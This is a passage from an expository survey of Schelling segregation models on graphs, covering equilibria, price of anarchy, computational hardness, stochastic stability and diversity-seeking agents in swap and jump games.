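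The best placement cannot reach a total of n, because somewhere an A is next to a B. Its total is at most n − 1/a − 1/b, so the price of anarchy is at most

(n − 1/a − 1/b) / (a − 1)

The formula gives 2.04 for two groups of 50 and about 11 for groups of 10 and 90. With equal groups it simplifies to 2(n + 2)/n, which is 3 for four agents and approaches 2 as the population grows. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* gave an earlier upper bound of 4.

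*Schelling Games on Graphs* gives an example in which one agent blocks a swap that would roughly double the total utility. Nine type-B agents occupy leaves attached to a hub, and the hub is also joined to one member of a clique of eight. Type-A agents occupy the hub and the clique. Every B has a share of 0, so the total utility is 8.1. If the A on the hub swapped with one of the Bs, the total would rise to about 16.7. That A refuses because its only neighbour would then be a B, and its share would fall from 1/10 to 0.

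### Bounds for particular graphs

Bilò and colleagues also found bounds for two types on particular graphs. In this table τ = 1, any two agents may swap, and both types have at least two members:

| Graph | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Ring | (n − 2)/b if a is even, (n − 2)/(b + 1) if a is odd |
| Δ-regular, Δ = 2α or 2α + 1 | At most 2 + 1/α |
| Board with edges, four neighbours | 2 |
| Board with edges, eight neighbours | At most 8, and at most 2.5 if both sides have 80 squares or more |

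The bounds for regular graphs and boards hold however unequal the groups are, unlike the general bound. In a regular graph, an A with a low share has many B neighbours. At equilibrium those Bs must have high shares, or one of them would swap with the A. Their high shares raise the average. On a wrapped board with eight neighbours per square, α is 4, so the worst equilibrium has at least four-ninths of the best total.

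The bound for regular graphs holds even if only adjacent agents may swap. On other graphs, that restriction can leave total utility far below the best possible. Suppose two hubs are joined through a middle vertex. The first hub holds an A and has 48 B leaves, the second holds a B and has 49 A leaves, and the middle vertex holds a B. No two adjacent agents will swap, and the total utility is 0.52. Giving each type its own hub and leaves would raise it to 99.48. If distant agents could swap, any B leaf would swap with any A leaf, and each agent's share of same-type neighbors would rise from 0 to 1. Bilò and colleagues showed that with equal groups and local swaps, the price of anarchy can grow to almost 2n.

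On a regular graph of degree Δ, the best equilibrium has the same total utility as the best placement. The total utility is 2/Δ times the number of edges between like agents. Improving swaps always increase that number, so a placement with the most such edges is an equilibrium and has the highest total utility. This holds for any number of types. On irregular graphs, even the best equilibrium can have lower total utility than the best placement. *Schelling Games on Graphs* gives trees with two groups of equal size on which the price of stability approaches 4/3.

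### Jump games

The price of anarchy in jump games at τ = 1 also depends on group sizes. On a connected graph with at least two agents of each type, it can grow in proportion to n, again because of star graphs. If each of the k types has t agents, the price of anarchy is at most kt/(t − 1).

*Schelling Games on Graphs* proves this by considering an empty vertex with at least one occupied neighbour. Suppose a fraction p of its occupied neighbours are As and the rest are Bs. An A elsewhere could jump there and get a share of p, so in an equilibrium its share must already be at least p. Likewise, a B elsewhere must have a share of at least 1 − p. Their shares add up to at least 1, as in the argument for swaps. A small correction for agents next to the empty vertex leaves a total of at least t − 1.

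The bound is highest when each type has two members, where it equals 2k for k types. For two groups of 50, it is only about 2.04. Losses close to the maximum occur in tiny populations. One example has two As, two Bs and a hub with six arms, four of them one vertex long and two of them two vertices long. If each type fills a long arm, everybody has a share of 1, for a total of 4. If instead an A occupies the hub and the others occupy short arms, the hub A has a share of 1/3, the other A has 1, and the Bs have 0. No empty vertex would give either B a like neighbour, so this is an equilibrium, and its total of 4/3 is a third of the best.

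The best jump equilibrium may not be optimal either. *Schelling Games on Graphs* gives an example with a price of stability of 34/33, and reports that Kanellopoulos and colleagues have since raised this lower bound to about 2.

### Three or more types

Equal group sizes do not limit the loss in swap games with three or more types. *Schelling Games on Graphs* shows this with two agents of each type. For three types, the graph is a triangle with one leaf attached to each corner:

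| Corner | Agent on the corner | Agent on its leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | A |

Nobody has a like neighbour, so the total utility is 0. Any agent could gain by moving next to the other member of its type, but the agent giving up that place would still have no like neighbour, so it would refuse. If each type took one corner and its leaf, the total would be 4, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

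With only two types, any two non-adjacent agents of different types would swap if neither had a neighbour of its own type. Jump games avoid the problem because an agent can move without a partner.

### Counting content agents

When agents have thresholds, a content agent refuses every swap, however much it would help someone else. For example, suppose τ = 1/2 and the graph is a triangle with two leaves attached to each corner. Three Bs occupy the corners and six As occupy the leaves. Each B has two like neighbours out of four and is content. Each A is discontent because its only neighbour is a B, but no B will swap. If the Bs instead occupied one corner and its two leaves, all nine agents would be content.

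At τ = 1, the first placement would not be an equilibrium. A type-B agent on one corner would swap with a type-A agent below another corner, raising its share from 1/2 to 1 and the type-A agent's from 0 to 1/2. Less demanding agents can therefore leave others stuck in worse positions.

Chauhan and colleagues compared placements by dividing one plus the number of discontent agents in an equilibrium by one plus the number in the best placement. In this example the ratio is 7. They showed that for τ ≤ 1/2 it can be as high as one plus the size of the larger group, while the best equilibrium can have a ratio of 1. Their proof that it can go no higher assumes that only one type can be discontent in an equilibrium, which can fail when discontent agents are adjacent. On a path with agents in the order A B A A B B and τ = 1/2, the first A and the first B are both discontent, but the B would gain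 nothing by taking the A's place. The upper limit therefore needs a different proof.

The choice of ratio also makes the loss look larger. In the triangle example, counting content agents gives three instead of nine, a factor of 3 rather than 7. If the two groups are equal in size and all discontent agents belong to the same group, at least half of all agents are content.

When agents also have favourite places, an equilibrium can leave them both discontent and far from those places. Chauhan and colleagues described an equilibrium in which this happens to the whole smaller group, although another placement would make every agent content and put each one in its favourite place.

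### How much integration is lost

At τ = 1, even the best equilibrium can be almost completely segregated on a graph that could be fully integrated. *Schelling Games on Graphs* gives the example of a tree whose root has two children, each with the same number of leaves. If each child has 49 leaves, 51 As and 50 Bs fill the tree. In every swap equilibrium, the Bs occupy one child and its leaves, and the As occupy everything else. Only the root and the child holding a B have unlike neighbours. Another placement would give all 101 agents an unlike neighbour, so the price of stability for integration is 101/2. The equilibrium still has a total utility of about 100.5 out of a conceivable 101.

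On a connected graph with every node occupied, at least one agent of each type must have a neighbour of another type. The price of anarchy for integration is therefore at most n/k with k types, or n/2 for a swap game with two types. *Schelling Games on Graphs* shows that the n/k bound is exact. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* found that the price of stability on a path is at most a small constant.

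Jumps can remove all contact between the types. With two As and two Bs on a path of five vertices, the only equilibrium, up to swapping the types, is A A, an empty vertex, then B B. No agent there has an unlike neighbour, whereas every agent would have one in the order B A, empty, B A, so the price of stability for integration is infinite.

### If a planner chose the placement

A planner who could assign everyone a place would avoid bad equilibria but would still have to find a good placement. *Schelling Games on Graphs* proves that maximising total utility at τ = 1 is NP-hard for two types on graphs with empty places, by reducing the clique problem to it. To look for a clique of five in a graph, the reduction adds one vertex adjacent to all the others, puts a stubborn B on it, and places five As on the original vertices. An A with r like neighbours has a share of r/(r + 1), so the As can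 reach a total of 4 only if all five are adjacent to one another.

The same paper proves hardness for three or more types, even without empty places. *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (Bullinger, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2020) proves it for the remaining case, two types without empty places.

Maximising integration is hard too, even if the planner only wants to know whether everyone can have an unlike neighbour. *Schelling Games on Graphs* proves this starting from the problem of choosing a limited number of vertices that touch every edge of a graph. The proof adds a new vertex for each edge, joined to both of that edge's ends. If Bs occupy the chosen vertices and As all the others, every A has a B neighbour. Conversely, any placement that gives everyone an unlike neighbour yields a suitable set of vertices.

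Getting about half of the best total is much easier, and Bullinger and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can do it. For two types on a full connected graph, a random placement comes close. With 50 agents of each type, each agent has the same type as 49 of the other 99, so the expected total is 100 × 49/99, or about 49.5. The best total is below 100. For the same groups, the pairing argument guarantees a total of only 49 at a swap equilibrium, so in the worst case, letting agents trade places until nobody gains may do no better than placing them at random.

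On a large graph, the best placement can be hard to find even when there are few agents. The clique argument needs only one B and one A for each vertex of the clique, and known algorithms take steeply more time to find larger cliques. *The Parameterized Complexity of Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (2022) studies how the difficulty depends on features of the problem, both for total utility and for weaker standards.

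One of those standards is *Pareto optimality*, which requires that no other placement make one agent better off without making another worse off. A stricter one, from Bullinger and colleagues, applies the same test to each type's total utility. A placement is *perfect* if every agent has a utility of 1. If a perfect placement exists, every Pareto-optimal placement is perfect. At τ = 1, no perfect placement exists when two types fill a connected graph, because some A must be next to some B.

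Pareto optimality can favour segregation, even though a Pareto improvement makes no agent worse off. On the ring of twelve, everyone in Pairs has a share of 1/2. Moving to Blocks raises eight agents to 1 and leaves the other four at 1/2. At τ = 1, Pairs is therefore not Pareto optimal, although it is an equilibrium and gives everyone an unlike neighbour. At τ = 1/2, both placements are Pareto optimal, so a planner could choose Pairs, the integrated one, without making anyone worse off.

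## Can segregation last when everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood?

People sometimes move for a new job or because they misjudge a place they have visited, and each such move can disturb an equilibrium by giving others a reason to leave. Economists and physicists have studied whether an initially mixed placement can survive these disturbances when agents like an even mixture best, as Schelling's integrationist agents did. In most of their models, the city still becomes segregated.

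### Which placements survive mistakes

*Is Segregation Robust?* (Bøg, 2007) presents a model small enough to work through by hand, in which agents sit on a ring and care only about their two immediate neighbours. An agent's utility is 1 with one neighbour of each type, 0 with two of the other type, and between 1/2 and 1 with two of its own type. At each step, a randomly chosen agent considers a random new spot and inserts itself there if it would gain. Otherwise it nearly always stays, but it occasionally moves by mistake. The probability of a mistake is ε^c, where ε is small and the exponent c is larger for worse mistakes. In Bøg's simulations, c is 2 for a move that leaves the agent's utility unchanged and 3 for a move from two neighbours of its own type to two of the other type.

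Suppose four As and four Bs sit in pairs, so that everyone has a utility of 1. A single mistake can lead to complete segregation:

```
A A B B A A B B    everyone has one neighbour of each type
A B B A A A B B    an A joins the other As by mistake (cost 2)
A A A A B B B B    the A left on its own follows, and gains
```

A single mistake can also lead back, but it is a worse one:

```
A A A A B B B B
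A A A B B A B B    an A moves in among the Bs by mistake (cost 3)
A A B B A A B B    an A with two like neighbours joins it, and gains
```

If ε is 0.01, an agent makes the first mistake once in 10,000 opportunities and the second once in a million. The first is 1/ε times as likely as the second, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the process spends nearly all its time in segregated placements when ε is small. In this example, the segregated placements are the only *stochastically stable* ones, meaning the only ones whose long-run share of time does not shrink to zero as ε does.

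With only two kinds of settled placement, the stochastically stable kind is the one that is harder to leave. With more, the calculation finds, for each kind, the set of routes from all the others with the lowest total resistance, a measure of how unlikely the moves are. The kind with the lowest total is stochastically stable. On larger rings, merging two clusters still has a resistance of 2 and splitting one still has a resistance of 3, and Bøg proved that only complete segregation is stochastically stable.

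The economist Peyton Young had obtained this result for a similar ring in a 1998 book. Young's agents want at least one of their two neighbours to be like themselves, and two agents trade places if this makes them better off overall. Any placement that satisfies everyone can last if agents make no mistakes, but when they make rare mistakes, only complete segregation is stochastically stable. In 2001, Young showed that the same is true if agents most prefer having one neighbour of each type.

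Preferring a mixture does make segregation easier to undo. In Bøg's version with agents who need only one like neighbour, an A that moves in among the Bs by mistake attracts no other As, because they are already content, so splitting a cluster takes two mistakes.

### Zhang's board

Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, proved a similar result for a full, wrapped board. Every agent likes an even mixture best, but if it cannot have one, it would rather be in the majority than in the minority. If s is an agent's like-neighbour share, its utility is

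u(s) = 2Zs, for s ≤ 1/2

u(s) = 2Z − M − 2(Z − M)s, for s > 1/2

Here an agent's utility is Z in an even mixture, M with only like neighbours and 0 with no like neighbours, where Z > M > 0. In Zhang's simulations, Z is 1, M is 0.6 and each agent has eight neighbours. Utility therefore rises from 0 with no like neighbours to 1 with four, then falls more slowly to 0.6 with eight.

At each step, chance picks two agents from different neighbourhoods. One can pay the other to agree to a swap, so only their combined utility matters. If it is V now and would be U after swapping, they swap with probability

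e^(λU) / (e^(λU) + e^(λV))

λ measures how much neighbours matter compared with everything else. When λ is 0, the agents accept or reject a proposed swap with equal probability. When it is very large, they almost never accept a swap that lowers their combined utility. Zhang calls such a swap a mistake, but notes that it could equally reflect things the utility function leaves out, such as schools or parks.

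Suppose an A with share s leaves a vertex and a B takes its place. The B's share there is 1 − s, so the utility enjoyed at that vertex changes by

u(1 − s) − u(s) = M(1 − 2s)

The value of an even mixture, Z, has cancelled out. If the B's old share was t, the pair's combined utility changes by 2M(1 − s − t), so it rises exactly when s + t < 1. Two agents with τ = 1 would swap under the same condition. Agents who most prefer an even mixture therefore trade places just as they would if they wanted only their own type around them.

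Each such trade also reduces the number of unlike edges, by an amount proportional to the pair's gain, so this number is a potential function. Zhang used it to find how often each placement occurs in the long run. If a placement has D unlike edges and each vertex has degree Δ, its probability is proportional to

e^(−λMD/Δ)

As λ grows, the model comes to spend almost all its time in the placements with the fewest unlike edges, which are the completely segregated ones. Zhang's simulations use λ = 10, so each additional unlike edge divides a placement's probability by about 2.1.

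As in Schelling's experiments, movers ignore their effect on their neighbours, so a swap that benefits both agents can leave others without the even mixture they had.

### Why segregated boards rarely tip

Zhang extended Schelling's idea of tipping from one neighbourhood to the whole city. An equilibrium *tips* when enough mistakes accumulate to move the city out of the equilibrium's basin of attraction, which is the set of placements from which agents can reach the equilibrium without another mistake. The agents' own mistakes start the process in Zhang's model, whereas Schelling's model needed something outside the neighbourhood to start it.

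Zhang's formula gives the chance that an A and a B will swap in three different equilibria, with λ = 10:

| Where the two agents live | Like neighbours of each | Change in combined utility | Chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 4 of 8 | 0 | 50% |
| Stripes two rows wide | 5 of 8 | −0.3 | 4.7% |
| Deep inside separate areas | 8 of 8 | −1.2 | 0.0006% |

On the checkerboard, everyone has the highest possible utility, but nothing discourages the first swap. That swap leaves some As and Bs with only three like neighbours, and these As and Bs then gain by trading places. In Zhang's simulation on a 30 by 30 board, the checkerboard began to break up at once.

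The stripes lasted a little longer. They started with 1,260 unlike edges, and mistakes raised this to 1,359 before beneficial swaps took over and the number fell sharply. If each type fills one solid band, only 180 unlike edges remain. Agents on the boundary between bands have five like neighbours, so they make mistakes as readily as agents in the stripes did, but their mistakes only roughen the boundary. To return to the peak of 1,359, the city would need to gain more than 1,100 unlike edges through swaps that mostly make people worse off.

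Zhang measures an equilibrium's resistance to tipping by how soon the city is expected to return to it. By a standard theorem, this expected return time is the reciprocal of the share of time the city spends there. The two parts of Zhang's main result, that complete segregation is the most resistant to tipping and that it occurs almost all the time, are therefore the same claim.

Z does not appear in the formula, so segregation would be no less stable if people liked mixed neighbourhoods more. Once the city has separated, mixed neighbourhoods exist only along the boundary, so most people can choose only between living entirely among their own type and entirely among the other. M measures how much they prefer living among their own type. If M were 0, no swap would change the pair's combined utility, and every placement would be equally likely. If people preferred being surrounded by the other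 type, M would be negative, and the most mixed placements would be the most likely.

The cancellation also depends on Zhang's straight-line utilities. With curved utilities, the number of unlike edges may no longer track the swappers' gains. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012) worked out conditions under which a potential function exists for a broader range of utilities in *Dynamic Models of Residential Segregation*.

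### Separation without mistakes

In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) found that cities can segregate even if no agent makes mistakes. At each step, a randomly chosen agent moves to the best place available, breaking ties at random. *Biased* and *unbiased* agents both like an even mixture best. Biased agents would also accept a majority of their own type, but get nothing from being in a minority. Unbiased agents dislike being in a majority as much as being in a minority equally far from an even mixture.

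On a board of 100 by 100 squares, 8,000 agents placed at random formed just over 2,000 clusters. After 50 million steps, a city of biased agents was almost completely segregated, with about 12 clusters, while a city of unbiased agents still had about 1,700. Evenly mixed vacancies soon run out, and agents then have to choose between places where they would be in the majority and places where they would be in the minority. Biased agents choose the majority, which drives the segregation.

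On a ring, however, even unbiased agents separate completely. Pancs and Vriend proved this for two groups of equal size and any window, provided that each group has more members than the window covers on one side. As on Schelling's line, agents move by squeezing in between others, so an evenly mixed spot always exists. With a window of four, for example, each gap between neighbours has eight people around it, and on average over the whole ring, four of the eight are As. Moving along by one gap changes the number of As by at most one, so it cannot jump from below four to above four and must be exactly four at some gap.

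Every mover therefore goes to an evenly mixed spot and never has to choose between being in the majority and being in the minority. Once the ring has separated into two blocks, the only such spots are at the two boundaries. Each newcomer takes one and pushes earlier arrivals deeper into their own block, so the blocks remain even though people keep moving. The proof shows that from any starting placement, chance can produce four As next to four Bs, and that newcomers at the boundary between them can then build two complete blocks.

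With ten agents of each type and a window of four, the ring has 18 fully mixed equilibria in which everyone has exactly four like neighbours. None of 1,000 simulations stayed in one, because agents with equally good alternatives kept moving. When indifferent agents stayed put, three of 1,000 runs ended in a mixed equilibrium and the other 997 still separated completely.

The difference between the board and the ring comes from how agents move, not from the number of dimensions. Pancs and Vriend also tried a ring with 25 fixed places, five of them empty. As on the board, unbiased agents did not segregate there.

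Separation on the ordinary ring can also be slow and uneven. In one run with 100 agents of each type, the number of clusters stayed at only 12 for almost 100,000 steps, then suddenly rose back to 75 and even reached 100. This can happen when a cluster shrinks to four agents. An agent of the other type that moves into the middle then has four like and four unlike neighbours, and others follow it. Pancs and Vriend wrote in their 2003 paper that such preferences "will" lead to segregation, but changed this to "may" in the published version (2007). They still doubted that policies promoting openness and tolerance could integrate a city.

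### Taking other people's losses into account

If segregation arises because movers ignore their effect on others, making them consider that effect should reduce segregation. Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, calculated how much they must consider it. Their model city consists of many separate blocks of flats. The basic model has only one type of agent, and segregation means that some blocks are crowded while others are empty. An agent's utility rises from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls to m in a full one, where m is between 0 and 1. Half of the flats are occupied, so everyone could have a utility of 1.

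Agents consider random moves. Let g be the mover's own gain and G the total gain to everyone, including the mover. The agent accepts a move with probability 1/(1 + e^(−C/T)), where T is the amount of noise and

C = g + α(G − g)

The agent is entirely selfish when α is 0 and gives everyone's utility equal weight when α is 1. One can also think of α as a tax that charges movers for a fraction of the harm they do to others.

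With little noise, selfish agents abandon some blocks and crowd into the rest. When m was 0.5, agents who could have filled 36 blocks halfway instead filled 20 of them to about 90%. Occasionally an agent makes a bad move out of a half-full block, which makes the block slightly less attractive to those who remain. They leave too, and the block empties. They spread out over many other blocks, so each of these becomes only slightly too full.

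This happens even when m approaches 0 and a full block is as bad as an empty one. Grauwin and colleagues' potential function for selfish agents sums, over all blocks, the area under the utility curve from zero to the block's density. When m = 0, the area per resident is 0.5 if blocks are half full but 0.59 if they are 71% full. Selfish moves therefore lead to blocks that are 71% full, where each resident's utility is only 0.59.

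The city stays evenly spread if α is at least

1/(3 − 2m)

This is 1/3 when m = 0, 1/2 when m = 0.5 and about 0.71 when m = 0.8. Economists would normally expect that movers must pay the full cost they impose on others, so Grauwin and colleagues were surprised that a third could be enough. But a small tax may achieve nothing. When m = 0.8, average utility does not improve until α exceeds 0.2.

Pancs and Vriend concluded that simply rewarding moves that increase integration, or taxing moves that increase segregation, would not work. Grauwin and colleagues' tax is more exact because it depends on how each move affects every other resident's utility, but that effect would be hard to measure in a real city.

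With two types, selfish agents end up in blocks of a single type, and a high enough α again produces a mixed city. However, these agents care only about how many flats in their block their own type occupies, so they treat an unlike neighbour the same as an empty flat and do not want to live with the other type.

### One unusual agent, different mistakes and long waits

In Bøg's ring model, a single agent with a different second choice can reverse the prediction. Bøg's "social activist" also likes one neighbour of each type best, but would rather have two unlike neighbours than two like ones. In the row A A A A B B B B, an A activist with an A on each side would choose to move in among the Bs. Another A would then gain by joining it, so a cluster can split without anyone making a mistake. Bøg proved that if everyone else has the usual preferences, one activist makes full integration the only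 outcome in which the process can settle, even without mistakes. The activist would make no difference under Pancs and Vriend's rule, because agents who always move to the best spot never take their second choice.

The outcome also depends on which mistakes people make. In the example with eight agents, a single mistake was enough to move from segregation to integration or back, and only segregation was stochastically stable because leaving it took a worse mistake. If all mistakes were equally likely, the integrated placement would be stochastically stable too. Bøg cites a result by Bergin and Lipman that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any placement that can persist without mistakes can become stochastically stable. Zhang's rule and Bøg's both assume that people make a mistake less often when it lowers their utility more. This assumption is plausible, but the result depends on it. More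 noise can also prevent separation. In Grauwin and colleagues' model, residents spread evenly across the city when the noise level T is high.

Stochastic stability describes the very long run, which may never arrive. When Bøg simulated agents who prefer a mixture, with ε = 0.05, rings of 40 or more agents did not reach complete segregation in 10 million steps. Rings of 100 agents spent 95% of that time with between 7 and 12 clusters of each type, compared with 25 under full integration. Rings that started completely segregated did not stay that way. With ε = 0.02, a ring of 20 agents was completely segregated 23% of the time, and a ring of 100 less than 1% of the time.

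To separate completely, the ring has to lose one cluster after another. But as a cluster shrinks, its members are randomly picked less often and members of larger clusters more often, so agents are more likely to join it than to leave. Bøg used a simplified version of this process to argue that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that the same applies to Young's models. Integration by activists is also slow. When activists made up a tenth of the population and nobody made mistakes, full integration took an average of 640 turns per agent on a ring of 20 and about 25,000 on a ring of 40. A ring of 100 did not fully integrate within 10 million steps.

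Zhang's board separated much faster. Its 900 agents were highly segregated within 28,000 steps because, once the mixed pattern had broken up, most of the swaps agents wanted to make led towards segregation.

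## What equilibria arise on graphs when agents seek variety or a preferred mix?

Unlike Zhang's agents, those in *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* never make mistakes or pay each other to swap, and they get no utility from living entirely among their own type.

These agents count themselves, so an agent's share, f, is (like neighbours + 1)/(all neighbours + 1). Their utility is *single-peaked*, rising from 0 at f = 0 to its peak at f = Λ, then falling back to 0 at f = 1. The falling side mirrors the rising side, stretched or squeezed to span the range from Λ to 1. With Λ = 1/3, for example, a share of 2/3 is halfway down the falling side and gives the same utility as a share of 1/6, halfway up the rising side. With Λ = 1/2, the two sides are exact mirror images, so shares of 1/3 and 2/3 give equal utility.

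The paper bases these preferences on the US General Social Survey. In 2018, 82% of respondents favoured living where half their neighbours were black or had no view either way, but only 33% favoured it. The survey is therefore better evidence that people accept a mixture than that they seek one.

### Swaps with a low peak

If Λ is at most 1/2, improving swaps on a regular graph always end. When an A and a B swap there, each agent's old like neighbours become the other's unlike ones, so both shares change by the same amount. An agent at the peak has nothing to gain, which leaves three possibilities:

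- **Both start below the peak.** If the A's share is f, the B's share in the A's place would be at least 1 − f. When Λ ≤ 1/2, that is worth no more than f, so the B would get no more utility there than the A did. The same holds for the A in the B's place, so they cannot both gain.
- **The A starts below the peak and the B above it.** The B's share in the A's place would be over 1/2, still above the peak, so the B gains only if its share falls. The A's share then falls too, taking it further below the peak.
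- **Both start above the peak.** They can both gain, but only if both shares fall.

In every improving swap, each of the two agents therefore loses at least one like neighbour, and the number of like edges falls by at least two. A regular graph with m edges allows at most m/2 such swaps. *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* proves a limit of m swaps for almost regular graphs, where degrees differ by at most one. In the threshold game with τ ≤ 1/2, improving swaps instead reduce the number of unlike edges.

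Suppose agents prefer a like share of Λ = 1/2, counting themselves, on a wrapped board where each cell has eight neighbours. If an A agent and a distant B agent each have six like neighbours, swapping places lowers both their shares from 7/9 to 3/9, which is slightly closer to 1/2. Both agents therefore agree to swap, and the number of edges between like agents falls by eight.

This result depends on agents counting themselves. If they did not, an A with share s and a distant B with share t would have shares of 1 − t and 1 − s after trading places. With Λ = 1/2, each would get the other's old utility, so they could never both gain, and a board divided into two separate halves would be an equilibrium. When agents do count themselves, an A and a B deep inside their own halves each have a share of 1 and a utility of 0. Trading places gives each a share of 1/9 and a slightly higher utility, so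 the separate halves break up. This requires agents to prefer being the only one of their type in a neighbourhood to having no unlike neighbours, which is a strong assumption about people.

### Swaps with a high peak

If Λ is above 1/2, even a ring may have no equilibrium. An agent on a full ring can have a share of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it now prefers 2/3 to 1/3 and either of them to 1. With three As and three Bs on a ring of six, somebody always wants to swap:

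```
A A A B B B    the second and fifth agents have only like neighbours, and swap
A B A B A B    everyone is outnumbered; the first and second agents swap
B A A B A B    the fourth and fifth agents are outnumbered, and swap
B A A A B B    two blocks again
```

These are the only possible patterns, apart from rotations, reflections and swapping the types. Runs of two would give every agent a share of 2/3, but three agents cannot be split into runs of two.

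With Λ = 1/2, agents would gain nothing from the second swap, so the alternating pattern is an equilibrium. The cycle would return if agents broke the tie in favour of being in the majority, but swaps would still always end if they broke it in favour of being in the minority.

On irregular graphs, swaps can cycle even with a low peak such as Λ = 1/2. But every *bipartite* graph has an equilibrium at that peak, because the smaller group can occupy vertices that are not adjacent to one another. A bipartite graph is one whose vertices fall into two sets with no edges inside either set, and all trees are bipartite. On the ten-vertex tree that has no equilibrium at τ = 1, for instance, five Bs can take five of the six leaves. Each B then has one A neighbour and a share of 1/2, so no B will agree to move. The paper leaves open whether every graph has a swap equilibrium for Λ ≤ 1/2.

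### Jumps

Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games*, gave agents the same utility but let them jump to empty places. An isolated agent counts only itself, so its share is 1 and its utility is 0. For Λ ≥ 1/2, two As and a B on a ring of five places never settle:

```
A B A . .    the B has a share of 1/3 and jumps to a place with one A beside it
A . A B .    the first A is isolated and jumps to the other side of the B
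. . A B A    the first pattern again, shifted
```

Both As want to be next to the B, but the B wants only one of them there. An A that is not next to the B can always jump there, so any equilibrium would need an A on each side of the B. But then the B would leave, so no equilibrium exists.

The same jumps can continue forever on a path of five places. This path still has an equilibrium, B A A followed by two empty places, so the example does not show Friedrich and colleagues' further claim that equilibria can be missing on paths. The B has a share of 1/2, and the second A cannot move next to it because the B's only neighbouring place is full. Agents who start from A B A never reach this equilibrium, since each has only one improving jump whenever it moves.

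Jumps can cycle even when the peak is low and the graph is regular. A jump leaves the agent's old place empty, whereas a swap fills it, so the old neighbours may have no unlike neighbour left. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' cycles, an A improves its share from 3/5 to 1/2 but leaves two Bs with only like neighbours. The Bs then move and spoil the mixture elsewhere. At Λ = 1/2, a single empty place is enough for a cycle on some regular graphs. On a ring with one empty place, however, each jump adds at least one agent with an unlike neighbour, so n agents make at most n jumps.

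Deciding whether improving jumps can reach an equilibrium from a given starting placement is NP-hard for every peak. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also NP-hard when some agents are stubborn, but Friedrich and colleagues left open how hard this is when none are.

### How much mixing the two games guarantee

Both papers measure equilibria by the degree of integration, the number of agents with an unlike neighbour. In both games, an equilibrium cannot contain an A and a B that both lack unlike neighbours. In the swap game, the two would trade places. In the jump game, some empty place is next to an agent, and whichever of the two differs in type from that agent would jump there.

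All members of at least one type therefore have an unlike neighbour. If the smaller group has b members, at least b + 1 agents are integrated in this sense. This lower bound is 51 for two groups of 50, but only 11 for groups of 10 and 90.

| | Swaps | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Regular graphs, Λ ≤ 1/2 | Always end | Can cycle |
| Rings, Λ > 1/2 | May have no equilibrium | May have no equilibrium |
| Price of anarchy for integration | At most Δ and at most n/(b + 1) | At most Δ and at most n/(b + 1) |
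| Price of stability, equal groups | 1 on regular graphs for 1/(Δ + 1) ≤ Λ ≤ 1/2 | Can approach 2 for Λ ≥ 1/2 |

Here Δ is the highest degree in the graph. When one group is tiny, even the best jump equilibrium can be far worse than the optimum. Take a hub with nine neighbours, attach an extra vertex to one of those neighbours, and place nine As and one B on these eleven vertices. With the B on the hub and the extra vertex empty, all ten agents have an unlike neighbour. But for Λ ≥ 1/2 the B prefers the extra vertex, where its own type's share of the neighbourhood, counting itself, is 1/2 instead of 1/10. In every equilibrium, only the B and one A have an unlike neighbour, so the price of stability is 10/2 = 5.

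The degree of integration also counts agents who have very little contact with the other type. In a clique of 50 As and one B, all 51 agents count as integrated, although each A has 49 like neighbours and only one unlike neighbour. Friedrich and colleagues showed that total utility can fall much further short of its optimum than the degree of integration does, by an extra factor proportional to Δ.

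### Agents who want other types

Agents may also want as many unlike neighbours as possible. Narayanan, Sabbagh and Voudouris (2023), in *Diversity-Seeking Jump Games in Networks*, set utility equal to the share of unlike neighbours, or 0 for an isolated agent. Every tree then has a jump equilibrium, whereas some trees have none when agents want like neighbours. The price of anarchy is at most k/(k − 1) for k types of equal size, which is 2 for two types and about 1.11 for ten. This bound falls as k grows because unlike neighbours become easier to find. When agents want like neighbours, which become harder to find, the bound rises with k.

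Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-seeking Swap Games in Networks*, compared three utilities based on counts instead of shares. For an A with one A, three B and one C neighbour, they are:

| Utility | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if there is any unlike neighbour, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Difference-seeking | Unlike neighbours | 4 |
| Variety-seeking | Other types among the neighbours | 2 |

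Under all three utility functions, a sequence of improving swaps ends on every graph after at most m/2 swaps, where m is the number of edges. For difference-seeking agents, this is because each swap gives both agents at least one more neighbour of a different type, which adds at least two edges between agents of different types.

Suppose a variety-seeking agent of type A at vertex u considers swapping with one of type B at a non-adjacent vertex v. Types other than A and B count equally for both agents. If v has more of these types around it than u does, the B would lose at least one by moving and could at best offset that loss by gaining A neighbours, so it would refuse. If u has more, the A would refuse for the same reason. Both agents therefore gain only if the numbers are equal, u has an A neighbour but no B neighbour, and v has a B neighbour but no A neighbour. Each agent then leaves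 at least one like neighbour and finds none at its new vertex, so the number of unlike edges again rises by at least two. Adjacent agents never swap, because they remain neighbours and so only the other types could change their utilities, which cannot benefit both.

When variety-seeking agents move by jumping, they can keep moving forever. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three types of agent on a graph where every vertex has degree 3. A red agent with only blue neighbours jumps to a vertex where its neighbours include two other types. This leaves a blue agent with only green neighbours, so it jumps too, which leaves a green agent with only red neighbours. After the green agent jumps, the red agent again has only one other type around it, so it returns to its old vertex. The blue and green agents then return to theirs.

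Jumps can cycle because, unlike in a swap, no other agent has to agree to take the mover's old place. For example, a red agent may leave three blue neighbours for one blue and one green neighbour. It now has two types among its neighbours instead of one, but the graph has one fewer edge between agents of different types. The number of such edges, which rises with every swap, can therefore fall with a jump.

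Jumps do always end in four cases:

- There are only two types. An agent then moves only when it has no unlike neighbours, so nobody loses variety when it leaves, and total utility rises.
- Only one place is empty.
- No vertex has degree above 2.
- Every vertex has degree 3 and two places are empty.

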